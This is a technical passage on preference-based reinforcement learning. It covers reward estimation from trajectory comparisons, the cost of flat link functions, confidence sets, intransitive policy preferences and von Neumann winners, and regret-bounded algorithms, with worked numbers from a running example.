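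The order of the outcomes is sometimes enough to choose the best action. If transitions are deterministic, each action in the example leads to one known outcome, and the learner only needs to know which outcome is best. Longer episodes can also help. Suppose one episode contained ten rounds of the running example and returns added up. A judge who never errs would prefer a run with four Gs and six Bs, worth 4, to a run with ten Ms, worth 3. That single answer shows that M lies less than 0.4 of the way from B to G, so "risky" is better. Skalse and colleagues find that an error-free ranking of trajectory fragments determines everything about the reward except its scale in some processes, but leaves more undetermined in others.

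Another remedy is to ask the judge to compare gambles, which are probability distributions over trajectories. If the judge ranks them by expected return and makes no errors, the rankings determine the reward up to potential shaping, scale and its values on impossible transitions. In the running example, one question would be enough, namely whether the judge prefers M for certain or a gamble that gives G with probability 0.4 and B otherwise.

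### Estimating the reward from a limited number of answers

With finitely many answers, the learner has to estimate the probabilities. If the judge prefers G to M in 67 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference is log(67/33) = 0.71. To combine answers about many different pairs, the learner describes each trajectory by its features, as in the model of Pacchiano and colleagues, and fits one weight vector w to all the answers. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the features of the first trajectory minus those of the second, and let oᵢ be 1 if the judge prefers the first and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the w that maximises

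Σ [oᵢ log σ(w·xᵢ) + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − σ(w·xᵢ))] − (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where w·xᵢ is the predicted difference in score and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The sum is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers. Apart from the last term, this is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept, which the model doesn't need because the order of presentation makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives

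Σ (oᵢ − σ(w·xᵢ)) xᵢ = λw.

Each comparison thus pulls the weights along its own feature difference, and it pulls harder the more surprising the answer is.

The objective's last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, the estimate can be infinite. For example, if the judge prefers G to M in all 100 comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference between them grows. With regularisation at λ = 1 and a single weight for that difference, the estimate is 3.36.

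Regularisation also settles what the comparisons leave open. If the features are visit counts, the example has five unknown rewards, but comparisons determine only two differences in return. Infinitely many reward vectors fit equally well, and the penalty selects the shortest. With unlimited data and a very small λ, the learner arrives at these values:

| | "safe" | "risky" | M | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
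| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.53 | −0.47 |

None of the learned rewards is correct, but "risky, then G" still beats "safe, then M" by 0.7, "safe, then M" still beats "risky, then B" by 0.3, and the advantage of "risky" over "safe" is still 0.1.

Pavlovic and colleagues apply the same regression to continuous states and actions, where the number of features can be infinite. Without a strong penalty, the estimated reward function could become so irregular that their guarantees would be uninformative. They therefore increase the penalty as the number of episodes grows.

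### Crediting single steps

The regression also solves the credit assignment problem. Novoseller and colleagues do this with their linear link. They record each answer as y = ½ if the judge prefers the first trajectory and y = −½ otherwise, and regress y on the difference in visit counts. The estimated rewards are

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, where M = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here M is a matrix (not the state M), I is the identity matrix, and xᵢxᵢᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of xᵢ. The units of the estimates absorb the slope of the link function.

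Suppose λ = 1 and the judge first prefers "risky, then G" to "safe, then M". With the five pairs in the order of the last table, the difference in visit counts is (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0). This comparison can't separate the effect of the action from that of the state, so the regression gives "risky" and G a reward of 0.1 each, and "safe" and M −0.1 each. Next, the judge prefers "risky, then G" to "risky, then B". "Risky" occurs in both runs and cancels, which leaves (0, 0, 0, 1, −1). The new estimates are −0.07 for "safe", 0.07 for "risky", −0.07 for M, 0.21 for G and −0.14 for B. The estimate for G is now three times the estimate for "risky", although both occurred in the same winning runs.

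Longer episodes work the same way. A step that both runs share has no effect on the estimate, and a step that occurs in many winning runs but few losing ones gains credit. The learner needs varied runs, because if two steps always occur together, as "safe" and M do, no number of comparisons can divide the credit between them.

In a Bayesian approach by Novoseller and colleagues, the learner keeps a normal distribution over possible rewards, with mean r̂ and covariance proportional to M⁻¹. The distribution is therefore narrow in directions that the comparisons have tested and wide in others. Novoseller and colleagues state that rewards drawn from it converge to the true ones. With a fixed horizon, this can only be true up to changes that cannot be detected from comparisons. One such change is raising all the rewards equally. Every run contains H visits, so the entries of every xᵢ add up to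 0, and no answer narrows the distribution in that direction. This change does not affect which policy is best.

The linear regression is convenient for proofs, but other models can replace it. In simulations with artificial judges, Novoseller and colleagues also tried two methods based on Gaussian processes, which can represent rewards that vary smoothly across states. All three methods worked well, and the Gaussian processes often worked best, although the regret analysis does not cover them.

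### The cost of a flat link

How precisely can the learner estimate a difference in return? The slope of the logistic link at a difference x is σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). It is 0.25 at x = 0 and falls towards 0 as x grows. If the judge compares the same two trajectories n times, the share of answers in favour of one of them has standard error √(σ(1 − σ)/n). Dividing by the slope converts this into an error in the estimated difference:

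standard error = 1/√(nσ′).

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.21 when the true difference is 0.7, and about 1.2 when it is 5. The second estimate is less precise because the size of the difference is inferred from how often the judge chooses the worse trajectory. At a difference of 5, this happens only about once in 150 comparisons, so 100 comparisons typically contain one error or none. About half the time all 100 answers agree, and an estimate without regularisation is then infinite, so 1.2 is only a rough guide.

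The flatness constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all possible return differences. If the differences range from −D to D, the logistic link with β = 1 gives κ = 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D).

| Largest difference D | κ | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 at D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 130 |
| 5 | 150 | 3,800 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 550,000 |

When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, D can be as large as H, so κ grows exponentially with the horizon. Pavlovic and colleagues' regret bound includes κ as a factor. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons for their general method contains κ², which is nearly 500 million when D = 10.

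The learner can often avoid the worst case. Suppose two trajectories differ by 10 in reward, and the learner also has four trajectories at equal intervals between them. It can estimate the five differences of 2 and add them up. This takes about 6,000 comparisons in total for a standard error of 0.2, whereas comparing the two original trajectories directly takes 550,000. Wang and colleagues conjecture that their bound could use the slope near the differences that matter instead of the smallest slope anywhere, which might remove the exponential dependence on H.

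The exponential growth also depends on the logistic form. The linear link has a constant slope of at most 1/(2D), so κ can be as low as 2D. For D = 10, κ can be as low as 20 under the linear link but is about 22,000 under the logistic link. The two links imply very different rates at which a judge misses a large difference, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

Changing the judge's reliability β helps only to a limited extent. When returns differ by at most 1, κ is about 40 at β = 0.1, 5 at β = 1 and 2,200 at β = 10. It is large at low β because the judge's answers barely depend on the returns, and at high β because the judge rarely makes the errors that reveal how large a difference is.

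### Confidence sets

A learner that chooses its own comparisons needs the set of reward functions that are still plausible, as well as the one that fits best. Pacchiano and colleagues construct a set of weight vectors that contains the true one with high probability.

The regularised estimate of the weight vector may be longer than the known limit W. If it is, the first step is to replace it with a vector w̄ of length at most W, chosen so that its predictions for the comparisons already made are as close as possible to those of the original estimate. This projection measures closeness mainly by predicted answers, not by the weights themselves. In the example with 100 unanimous answers and W = 1, it reduces the estimated difference from 3.36 to 1.

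The confidence set then consists of every w that satisfies

κλ‖w − w̄‖² + Σ ((w − w̄)·xᵢ)² ≤ (2κb)².

Each term of the sum is the squared disagreement between w and w̄ about the score difference of one pair that the judge has compared. The set therefore contains the weight vectors that roughly agree with the estimate about past comparisons. Geometrically it is an ellipsoid, short in directions that the learner has tested often and long in the rest. The number b depends on the permitted probability of failure δ and grows slowly with the number of comparisons t:

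b = √λ · W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d · log(1 + tB/(κλd))),

where d is the number of features and B the limit on the length of a trajectory's feature vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the set after every episode, however long learning continues. Algorithms use such sets to decide which policies to run next.

This guarantee requires many more comparisons than a standard 95% interval. Suppose the learner wants to estimate only the difference between G and M, with one feature, λ = W = B = 1, κ = 5.1 and δ = 0.05. After 100 comparisons, the set extends 4.0 on either side of the estimate, although the learner knew from the start that the difference was at most 1. The standard error of 0.21 suggests a 95% interval of about ±0.42. Shrinking the set to ±0.1 takes about 380,000 comparisons, whereas the usual formula for a 95% interval gives about 1,700.

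Part of the gap arises because the confidence set gives a stronger guarantee than the usual interval, which is valid only for a number of comparisons fixed in advance. Most of the rest comes from κ. The width of the confidence set is proportional to κ, whereas the standard error is proportional to √κ even where the link is flattest. For κ = 22,000, this difference alone makes the set about 150 times wider.

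## When do trajectory comparisons rank policies?

The judge compares trajectories, but the learner has to choose a policy, and a policy can produce a different trajectory each time it runs. To rank two policies, theorists have to combine the judge's preferences over many possible pairs of trajectories. They do this in two ways, which can give different rankings.

### Two definitions

Pacchiano and colleagues apply the link function to the difference in value:

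Pr(π₁ ≻ π₂) = σ(V(π₁) − V(π₂)),

where V(π) is the value of π, or its expected score if scores are not sums of step rewards. Chen and colleagues instead average over runs:

T(π₁,π₂) = the average of Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), with τ₁ drawn from π₁ and τ₂ drawn independently from π₂.

T is π₁'s win rate, the share of comparisons it would win if the learner ran the two policies against each other many times. The learner cannot count the quantity in the other definition, because the judge never sees a value.

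In the running example, the values of "always risky" and "always safe" differ by 0.1, so the link of the difference is σ(0.1) = 0.525 at β = 1. The win rate instead weights the judge's preferences for G over M and for B over M by the chances of reaching G and B:

T(risky, safe) = 0.4 · 0.668 + 0.6 · 0.426 = 0.523.

The two numbers are almost the same, but they separate as the judge becomes more reliable.

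| β | Link of the value difference | Win rate of "risky" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.523 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.428 |
| Judge who never errs | 1 | 0.4 |

When β is about 4.9 or higher, the policy with the higher value loses most of its comparisons, because every win counts the same however large the difference in return. G is ahead of M by 0.7, and M is ahead of B by only 0.3. The value takes these sizes fully into account. At β = 10, however, the judge prefers G to M with probability 0.999 and M to B with probability 0.953, so both preferences are nearly certain. The result then depends on how often each outcome occurs, and "risky" leads to B more often than to G. At β = 1, the link is close to a straight line over the relevant range, so a larger difference still produces a proportionally larger share of wins.

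A reliable judge therefore ranks policies less faithfully than a noisy one. Suppose "risky" led to G with some other probability q. It would have the higher value whenever q is above 0.3, but it would win most comparisons only if q is above 0.307 at β = 1, 0.476 at β = 10, or 0.5 if the judge never errs. A small β narrows the range of q in which the two definitions disagree, but does not remove it.

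The two definitions can disagree because trajectories are random. If each policy always produces the same trajectory, there is only one pair to compare, and both definitions give σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)). They also rank policies identically under the linear link σ(x) = ½ + cx, even when transitions are random, because averaging the outputs of a linear function gives the same result as applying it to the average input.

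The reversal misleads only a learner that counts wins and ignores the trajectories. Suppose a learner compares 1,000 pairs at β = 10. About 400 of them match G against M, and M should win none or one of these. About 600 match B against M, and B should win about 28. A learner that knows the link and the transition probabilities can convert these win frequencies into differences in return, as in the previous section, and will find that "risky" has the higher value. It would reach the wrong conclusion only if M beat G about five times.

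### Policies that beat each other in a circle

Win rates can reverse the order of two policies' expected returns, even when the judge never errs. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) begins with an example in which one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first policy has ten times the expected return but loses 90% of its comparisons. With more than two policies, win rates may fail to produce any ranking.

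They then construct a process with six states and two steps, in which the only choice is between three actions in the start state.

| Action | Return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| a₁ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a₂ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

Action a₁ beats a₀ in 80% of comparisons, since a₀ usually earns only 0.01. Action a₂ beats a₁ in 60%. But a₀ beats a₂ in 52%, because it wins whenever a₂ earns nothing (probability 0.4) and when a₂ earns 0.5 and a₀ earns 1 (probability 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12). Each action therefore loses to one of the others in most comparisons.

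Xu and colleagues conclude that a unique optimal policy may not exist when comparisons are noiseless. "Optimal" must mean "preferred to the alternatives" here, because a₂ has the highest value. The preferences form a cycle even though every trajectory has a fixed return and the judge always picks the higher one. Certain sets of dice form the same kind of cycle, in which each die tends to beat the next one and the last tends to beat the first.

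Noise in the judge's choices can eliminate the circle. With a logistic judge and the same returns, the circle appears only when β exceeds about 270, because a noisier judge can hardly distinguish a return of 0.01 from 0. These particular returns make the threshold high. If the five possible returns were in the same order but evenly spaced from 0 to 1, β = 12 would be enough to produce the circle.

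The algorithms that Xu and colleagues propose count wins between policies and do not estimate returns, so they need an assumption that rules such cases out. They assume a constant C₀ > 0 such that, whenever π₁ has a higher value than π₂ from some state,

T(π₁,π₂) − ½ ≥ C₀ · (V(π₁) − V(π₂)).

Under this assumption, the policy with the highest value wins most of its comparisons against any policy of lower value. The running example violates the assumption at β = 10, where "risky" has a value 0.1 higher but a win rate of only 0.428. Xu and colleagues say that the assumption holds under the Bradley–Terry model. This is true if the model describes comparisons between policies, as Pacchiano and colleagues define it, but the assumption can fail if the model describes comparisons between trajectories.

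They prove that the assumption holds in two special cases. The first is when the link is linear. The second is when transitions and policies are both deterministic and the judge picks the higher return with the same probability, above one half, whatever the size of the difference. The policies must be deterministic because a policy that chooses randomly between G and B reintroduces randomness.

### When does a ranking have a best policy?

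Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, approach the problem from the other end. They start with preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, without asking how anyone obtained them. A classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then shows which of these preferences amount to maximising an expected reward. Four conditions are necessary and sufficient:

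- any two distributions are comparable;
- the preferences are transitive;
- mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred;
- if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The reward in this theorem may depend on the whole history. Ranking policies by value meets all four conditions, but ranking them by majority of comparisons violates transitivity, as the cycle of Xu and colleagues shows. So no reward function can reproduce the majority preferences among those three policies, even though a reward function generated all the judge's answers.

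Preferences can meet the first two conditions and still have no best policy. Suppose someone prefers a higher probability of "risky", except that they consider a probability of exactly 1 worse than any other. Any two policies are comparable and the preferences are transitive, but no policy is best, because 0.99 is better than 0.9, 0.999 is better still, and so on.

A best policy can exist even when the four conditions do not all hold. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a goal with an unacceptable event, where any distribution that rules out the event is better than any that does not. Distributions that rule it out are ranked by expected score, and the rest are ranked by the probability of the event. Best policies exist for this goal, but no reward function expresses it, because with any finite penalty, a small enough risk of the event would be acceptable in exchange for a slightly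 better score.

### Condorcet winners and von Neumann winners

When preferences between policies can be circular, the learner can look for a Condorcet winner, which is a policy that wins more than half of its comparisons against every other policy. In the running example at β = 10, "always safe" is the Condorcet winner. It beats "always risky" with probability 0.572 and also beats every policy that randomises between the two. In the construction of Xu and colleagues, none of the three actions is a Condorcet winner.

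A von Neumann winner only has to win at least half of its comparisons against every policy, and it may randomise. For Xu and colleagues' three actions, it takes a₀ with probability 5/21, a₁ with probability 1/21 and a₂ with probability 15/21. Each weight is proportional to the margin between the other two actions: 0.1 for a₂ over a₁, 0.02 for a₀ over a₂ and 0.3 for a₁ over a₀. Against a₀, the mixture wins with probability

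(5 · 0.5 + 1 · 0.8 + 15 · 0.48)/21 = 0.5,

and the same calculation gives 0.5 against a₁ and a₂. No policy can beat it more than half the time.

This mixture has value 0.265, less than the 0.3 of a₂, and it sometimes takes an action worth only 0.02. The loss can be much larger. Suppose one action always earns 0.01 and another earns 1 with probability 0.49 and otherwise nothing. The first action is then the von Neumann winner under a judge who never errs, and a learner that picks it gives up nearly all of the available value. Wang and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if the judge follows a hidden reward and transitions are deterministic. Some policy then always produces the best trajectory, which wins at least half the time against any other trajectory and so against any mixture.

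The case for the von Neumann winner is strongest when there is no hidden reward. If a judge's preferences between trajectories are circular, as in the earlier example of car journeys, the learner has no value to maximise. In voting theory, the von Neumann winner is called a maximal lottery, with options in place of policies and shares of voters in place of win rates. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Brandl and colleagues that choosing a maximal lottery is the only rule with two kinds of consistency. Roughly, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, so would the combined group, and adding near-copies of one option does not change the probabilities of the others.

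### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

The proof treats the choice of a policy as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and the first player's payoff is the win rate of the first policy against the second. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies. Let A be the matrix of their win rates against each other. Since there are no ties,

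T(π₁,π₂) + T(π₂,π₁) = 1,

and every policy wins half the time against itself.

A player may choose among these policies at random. If x and y are the two players' probabilities, the first player wins with probability xᵀAy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the first player can guarantee some number v, whatever the opponent does, and that the opponent can hold the first player to v:

v = max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

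The game is symmetric because exchanging the players replaces xᵀAy with 1 − xᵀAy, so the opponent can also guarantee a win rate of v. But by holding the first player to v, the opponent guarantees exactly 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v = ½. A choice of x that guarantees ½ is a von Neumann winner.

So far, x selects a deterministic policy before the episode begins. A single history-dependent policy can produce the same distribution over trajectories. After each history, it takes an action with the probability that the selected policy would take it, given the actions already taken. For example, a fair choice between "always left" and "always right" becomes a policy that first picks left or right with equal probability and then repeats that action. The winner may therefore need memory as well as randomness.

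Chen and colleagues' assumption that such a policy exists therefore holds for every process and judge, as Wang and colleagues point out. If the policy had to be deterministic, the assumption would rule out some cases, including Xu and colleagues' construction.

The proof does not give a practical way to find the winner, because A has one row for each deterministic history-dependent policy, and the number of these policies is enormous. Xu and colleagues set von Neumann winners aside for this reason, and Wang and colleagues describe Chen and colleagues' algorithm as computationally inefficient in general, even with finitely many states and actions.

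### A game on two copies of the process

Wang and colleagues avoid the enormous matrix by letting the two players act step by step. Each player controls an independent copy of the decision process, and the state of the game is the pair of current states. After H steps, the first player receives a payoff equal to the probability that the judge prefers the first player's trajectory to the second player's. The second player tries to minimize this payoff. A decision process with several players is called a Markov game.

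Each player may use only the history of their own copy. Without this restriction, a player who saw the other player's run going badly could switch to safe actions to protect the lead. A policy in the original problem has no opponent to watch, so this strategy would be useless there.

The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. By symmetry, each player wins half the time in equilibrium. No other policy can beat either player's policy more often than that, so each is a von Neumann winner of the original problem. A learner can therefore find a winner with methods developed for games with rewards.

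The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from being a winner. When π plays against itself, the gap equals 2 · max T(π′,π) − 1, where the maximum is over all policies π′. In the running example at β = 10, "always safe" has a gap of 0 and "always risky" has a gap of 2 · 0.572 − 1 = 0.144. A gap of at most ε means that no policy beats π with probability above ½ + ε/2.

### When the judge looks only at final states

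The game becomes much easier if the judge's answer depends only on the two final states. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a kitchen, which the judge inspects afterwards. In the running example, the judge's answer also depends only on the final states.

If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose only reward comes at the end and equals the probability that the final state beats the opponent's. A Markov policy solves this problem. But the opponent is learning too, so the reward for reaching a given state changes between episodes. Algorithms for adversarial decision processes can handle this. They guarantee low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight when the transition probabilities stay the same and an adversary picks new rewards in every episode.

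Wang and colleagues run two such algorithms against each other, an arrangement that self-play training methods also use. In each episode:

1. Each algorithm chooses a policy and runs it in its own copy.
2. The judge compares the two final states and reports y, which is 1 if the first is better and 0 otherwise.
3. The first algorithm receives y as its reward for the last action before the final state, and the second receives 1 − y. All other rewards are 0.

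After K episodes, the learner picks one of the first algorithm's K policies at random. To see why this works, suppose that each algorithm has regret at most G_K, and let π̄ and π̄′ be the random mixtures of the policies that the two algorithms have played. The expected rewards of the two algorithms add up to K. Adding the two regret guarantees and dividing by K gives

max T(π,π̄′) − min T(π̄,π) ≤ 2G_K/K,

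where the maximum and the minimum are over all policies π. The maximum is at least ½, because π̄′ wins half the time against itself. So π̄ wins with probability at least ½ − 2G_K/K against every policy, and its duality gap is at most 4G_K/K. If regret grows more slowly than K, the gap shrinks to zero.

For S states and A actions, an existing computationally efficient algorithm has regret of order √(S²AH³K), ignoring logarithmic factors, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, with one comparison in each. The method also extends to infinitely many states if transitions are linear in d known features. The best rate Wang and colleagues could use there was d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 128.

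The resulting policy has to remember which of the K policies it drew. Since only final states matter, a Markov policy can replace it. To construct it, the learner runs the mixture repeatedly, counts how often it takes each action in each state, and uses these frequencies as action probabilities. The proof requires on the order of H²SA/ε² additional episodes for this step, although the stated result omits the factor H².

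For judges who look at the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues keep a set of plausible models of the transitions and preferences. In each episode, they choose the policy with the best guaranteed win rate under the most favourable plausible model, then the opponent that most reduces that policy's win rate under the least favourable one. They use the judge's answer to narrow the set. They bound the number of episodes this method needs but not its computing time, and the bound requires the true transitions and preferences to belong to function classes known in advance. They leave open whether any method can find a von Neumann winner by solving a standard single-player problem.

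### Score regret and preference regret

A learner that makes mistakes while it learns can measure them in lost return or in lost comparisons. In episode k it runs two policies, πₖ and πₖ′. Pacchiano and colleagues define the score regret as

Σ [V(π\*) − ½V(πₖ) − ½V(πₖ′)],

where π\* has the highest value and the sum runs over all K episodes. Their preference regret is

Σ ½[Pr(π\* ≻ πₖ) + Pr(π\* ≻ πₖ′) − 1].

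If the preference between two policies is defined as the link function applied to the difference in their values, the same π\* is the right benchmark for both score regret and preference regret, because the link function is increasing. In the running example with β = 1, a learner that plays "always safe" twice in one episode adds 0.1 to the score regret and 0.025 to the preference regret.

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent up to constant factors when the bounds B and W on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors are at most 1:

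score regret/(2(e + 1)) ≤ preference regret ≤ score regret/2.

Their proof assumes that two policies differ in score by at most 1, whereas these bounds allow a difference of 2. The inequalities still hold in that range. For x between 0 and 2, σ(x) − ½ lies between 0.19x and 0.25x, so the preference regret is between 19% and 25% of the score regret. Larger bounds weaken the equivalence only gradually. If scores can differ by 10, the lower limit falls to 5%.

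Chen and colleagues define regret with win rates:

Σ [T(π\*,πₖ) + T(π\*,πₖ′) − 1],

where π\* is now a von Neumann winner. With this definition the equivalence breaks down. Consider 1,000 episodes of the running example at β = 10. A learner that always plays "safe" in both runs has a preference regret of 0 and a score regret of 100. A learner that always plays "risky" has a score regret of 0 and a preference regret of about 144. Each learner is perfect by one measure, while its regret by the other grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Under the linear link this cannot happen, because T(π₁,π₂) − ½ is then exactly c times the difference in value, and Chen and colleagues' regret is 2c times the score regret.

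## Which policies should a learner run and compare?

A learner that runs the same policy twice in an episode may learn nothing. In the running example, two runs of "always safe" both end in M, so the judge's answer is a fair coin flip. Two runs of "always risky" match G against B 48% of the time, which helps the learner estimate how far apart G and B are, but not where M lies between them. To learn which action is better, the learner has to run one against the other, and each such episode adds 0.05 to the score regret.

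Suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities and the judge is logistic with β = 1. After n episodes comparing "safe" with "risky", the estimated advantage of "risky" has a standard error of about 2.06/√n. The true advantage is 0.1, and reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 1,700 episodes. If the learner could see rewards, one visit to each of M, G and B would be enough. A learner that stops comparing too early may settle on the wrong action, while one that never stops has regret that grows in proportion to K.

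### Why the usual bonus does not work

Learners that observe rewards often explore by optimism. They add a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions they have tried less often, and use the Bellman equations to find the policy with the highest resulting estimate. If that policy earns less than estimated, the learner still corrects an overestimate.

Xu and colleagues point out that comparisons do not provide the estimates this needs, because adding a constant to the rewards changes the Q-values without changing any preference. Uncertainty about a whole run is also not the sum of the uncertainties about its steps. Consider a two-step task in which each action adds either w or −w to the score, and the learner does not know the number w. A run that adds w and then −w scores 0 whatever w is, so its score is certain. A run that adds w twice scores 2w, which is uncertain,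 but a bonus for each step would treat the two runs alike. Giving a bonus for the whole run would distinguish them, but Pavlovic and colleagues note that the learner would have to know the run before it began, which random transitions make impossible.

With comparisons, the learner incurs regret for both runs, but the judge's answer depends only on the difference between them. Novoseller and colleagues found that this mismatch keeps standard proofs from carrying over from the linear bandit problem, where the learner sees a noisy reward for each action.

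### Acting on a random guess

Novoseller and colleagues do without a bonus. Their algorithm, dueling posterior sampling, keeps one probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities and another over the rewards. The reward distribution comes from the Bayesian linear regression described earlier. The transition distribution comes from counting how often each next state has followed each state and action. In each episode, the learner

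1. draws a complete set of transition probabilities and rewards from the two distributions;
2. uses the Bellman equations to compute the best policy for that draw;
3. obtains a second policy from an independent draw;
4. runs both policies, asks the judge, and updates the distributions.

In the running example, suppose "risky" is the better action in a fraction q of the draws. The learner runs the two actions against each other with probability 2q(1 − q), and the episode's expected regret is 0.1(1 − q). At q = 0.5, half the episodes compare the two actions and the expected regret is 0.05. At q = 0.99, about 2% do, and the expected regret is 0.001. The learner therefore explores less as evidence accumulates, without needing a rule for when to stop.

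The proof that the learner eventually finds the best policy is by contradiction. If the learner stopped visiting some state–action pair, the distribution over that pair's reward would stay wide, and eventually a draw would be high enough for the learner to visit the pair again. To find out how fast regret grows, Novoseller and colleagues study the information ratio, which is the squared expected regret of an episode divided by the information that the episode gives about which policy is best. For S states and A actions, they show that this ratio is eventually at most SA/2 for each of the two policies. A deterministic Markov policy consists of SH choices among A actions, so identifying the best one takes at most SH log A units of information. Together, these bounds give regret of order S√(AHK log A).

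This was the first regret guarantee for learning from trajectory comparisons, but it is weak. It assumes the linear link and bounds the average regret over processes drawn from the learner's prior distribution, so regret on a particular process could be higher. It is also asymptotic, meaning it describes the growth of regret only after the estimates have stabilized. Xu and colleagues object that the estimates could take a number of steps exponential in H to stabilize, and that the computation is practical only for processes with a few states.

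The algorithm still did well in simulations. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on a six-state river with a small reward nearby and a large one far upstream, on random ten-state processes, and on the underpowered car. It clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to a posterior sampling algorithm that was given the rewards. In the river task, most versions learned fastest from the second most reliable of the judges tested. With the most reliable judge, they had more trouble abandoning the small reward.

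### Comparing actions one state at a time

Xu and colleagues break the task into many dueling bandit problems, one for each state, and solve them backwards from the end of the episode without estimating rewards. The simpler of their two algorithms, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), needs a simulator that can start a run in any state and a judge willing to compare partial runs. At the last step, the algorithm compares the actions available in each state and keeps the winner. At each earlier step, it compares actions again, continuing each run with the winners already found for the later steps. Two runs from the same state differ only in their first action and in chance events, so the learner does not have to work out which step deserves the credit.

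PPS inherits the assumption that a policy with a higher value also wins more often. In the running example with β = 1, "risky" wins 52.3% of its comparisons. PPS needs about 2,000 comparisons to separate this rate from 50% by two standard errors, slightly more than the 1,700 needed by a learner that uses the link and the transition probabilities. With β = 10, "risky" wins only 42.8% of its comparisons, so PPS chooses the wrong action.

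Errors at different steps can add up, so Xu and colleagues allow each state an error of about ε/H. They show that PPS finds a policy within ε of the best with on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons and H³SA/ε² simulator steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S counts a state at two different steps as two states. The result assumes strong stochastic transitivity between policies and rewards scaled so that values are at most 1.

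Without a simulator, the learner has to learn how to reach each state, and it cannot use the hidden reward to do so. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) therefore uses an artificial reward, which is 1 for reaching the target state and 0 otherwise. The learner can observe this reward, so it can use a standard algorithm to maximize it. Each time the learner reaches the target state, it takes one of two candidate actions and then follows the policy already found for later steps. After two arrivals, which may be many episodes apart, the judge compares the two trajectories from the target state onwards. If the episode budget for a state runs out, the policy keeps an arbitrary initial action there. This does little harm when the state is hard to reach, since a rarely visited state contributes little to the value of any policy.

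Xu and colleagues prove that both algorithms find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after finitely many steps. Both use a fixed amount of effort for learning and are judged only on the quality of the final policy. They are not designed to limit regret, so they suit a simulator better than a clinical trial.

### Keeping every policy that could be the best

Pacchiano and colleagues do aim to limit regret, and they allow scores that are not sums over steps. Their algorithm, Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (LPbRL), describes a policy π by its expected features φ(π), the average of the feature vectors φ(τ) over the trajectories it produces. If the three features in the running example indicate whether a run ended in M, G or B, then "always safe" has expected features (1, 0, 0) and "always risky" has (0, 0.4, 0.6).

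If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate φ(π) for any policy without running it. Each episode then has four steps.

1. Estimate the weights. The learner fits the regularised logistic regression to all past answers and, if necessary, shortens the result to obtain w̄, as described in the section on confidence sets.
2. Discard policies that are clearly worse than another. The learner keeps π only if, for every other policy π′,

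(φ(π) − φ(π′))·w̄ + γ · u(π,π′) ≥ 0.

The first term is the estimated lead of π over π′. The number u(π,π′) measures how uncertain this lead is, and γ sets how much that uncertainty counts in π's favor.

3. From the policies that remain, choose the two with the largest u(π₁,π₂).
4. Run both, ask the judge, and add the answer to the data.

The uncertainty is u(π,π′) = √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), where x = φ(π) − φ(π′). The matrix Λ starts as κλI, and each episode adds the table of products zzᵀ, where z is the difference in expected features between the two policies run. Differences similar to those already tested therefore have a small u. The confidence set for the weights uses the features of the trajectories that the judge saw, but the learner must choose between policies before it knows their trajectories. A term in γ covers the gap:

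γ = 2κb + 20BW√(d · log(K(1 + 2K)/δ)),

where b is the width defined earlier. With high probability, the best policy is never discarded.

The learner chooses the most uncertain pair only from policies that might still be the best. A policy remains a candidate only if its estimated shortfall is at most γu, so its regret is small when the uncertainty u is small. When u is large, running the pair reduces it, so the learner incurs large regret only in episodes that give it a lot of information.

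In the running example, any two policies differ by a multiple of the same vector, (−1, 0.4, 0.6). The learner therefore keeps every policy as a candidate until the estimated advantage of "risky" exceeds γu. Until then, the most uncertain pair is "always safe" and "always risky". After n episodes comparing these two, u is about 1/√n. Once the learner discards every policy except "always risky", it runs that policy against itself and incurs no more regret.

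With the constants in the proof, the learner needs about eleven million episodes before it discards "safe" when K = 20 million, W = 1.05, κ = 5.1, δ = 0.05 and λ = B = 1, which make γ about 326. Ordinary statistical methods would need only 1,700.

For known transitions, the theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues bounds the regret by

(4κb + 40BW√(d · log(K(1 + 2K)/δ))) · √(2Kd · log(1 + KB/(κd))).

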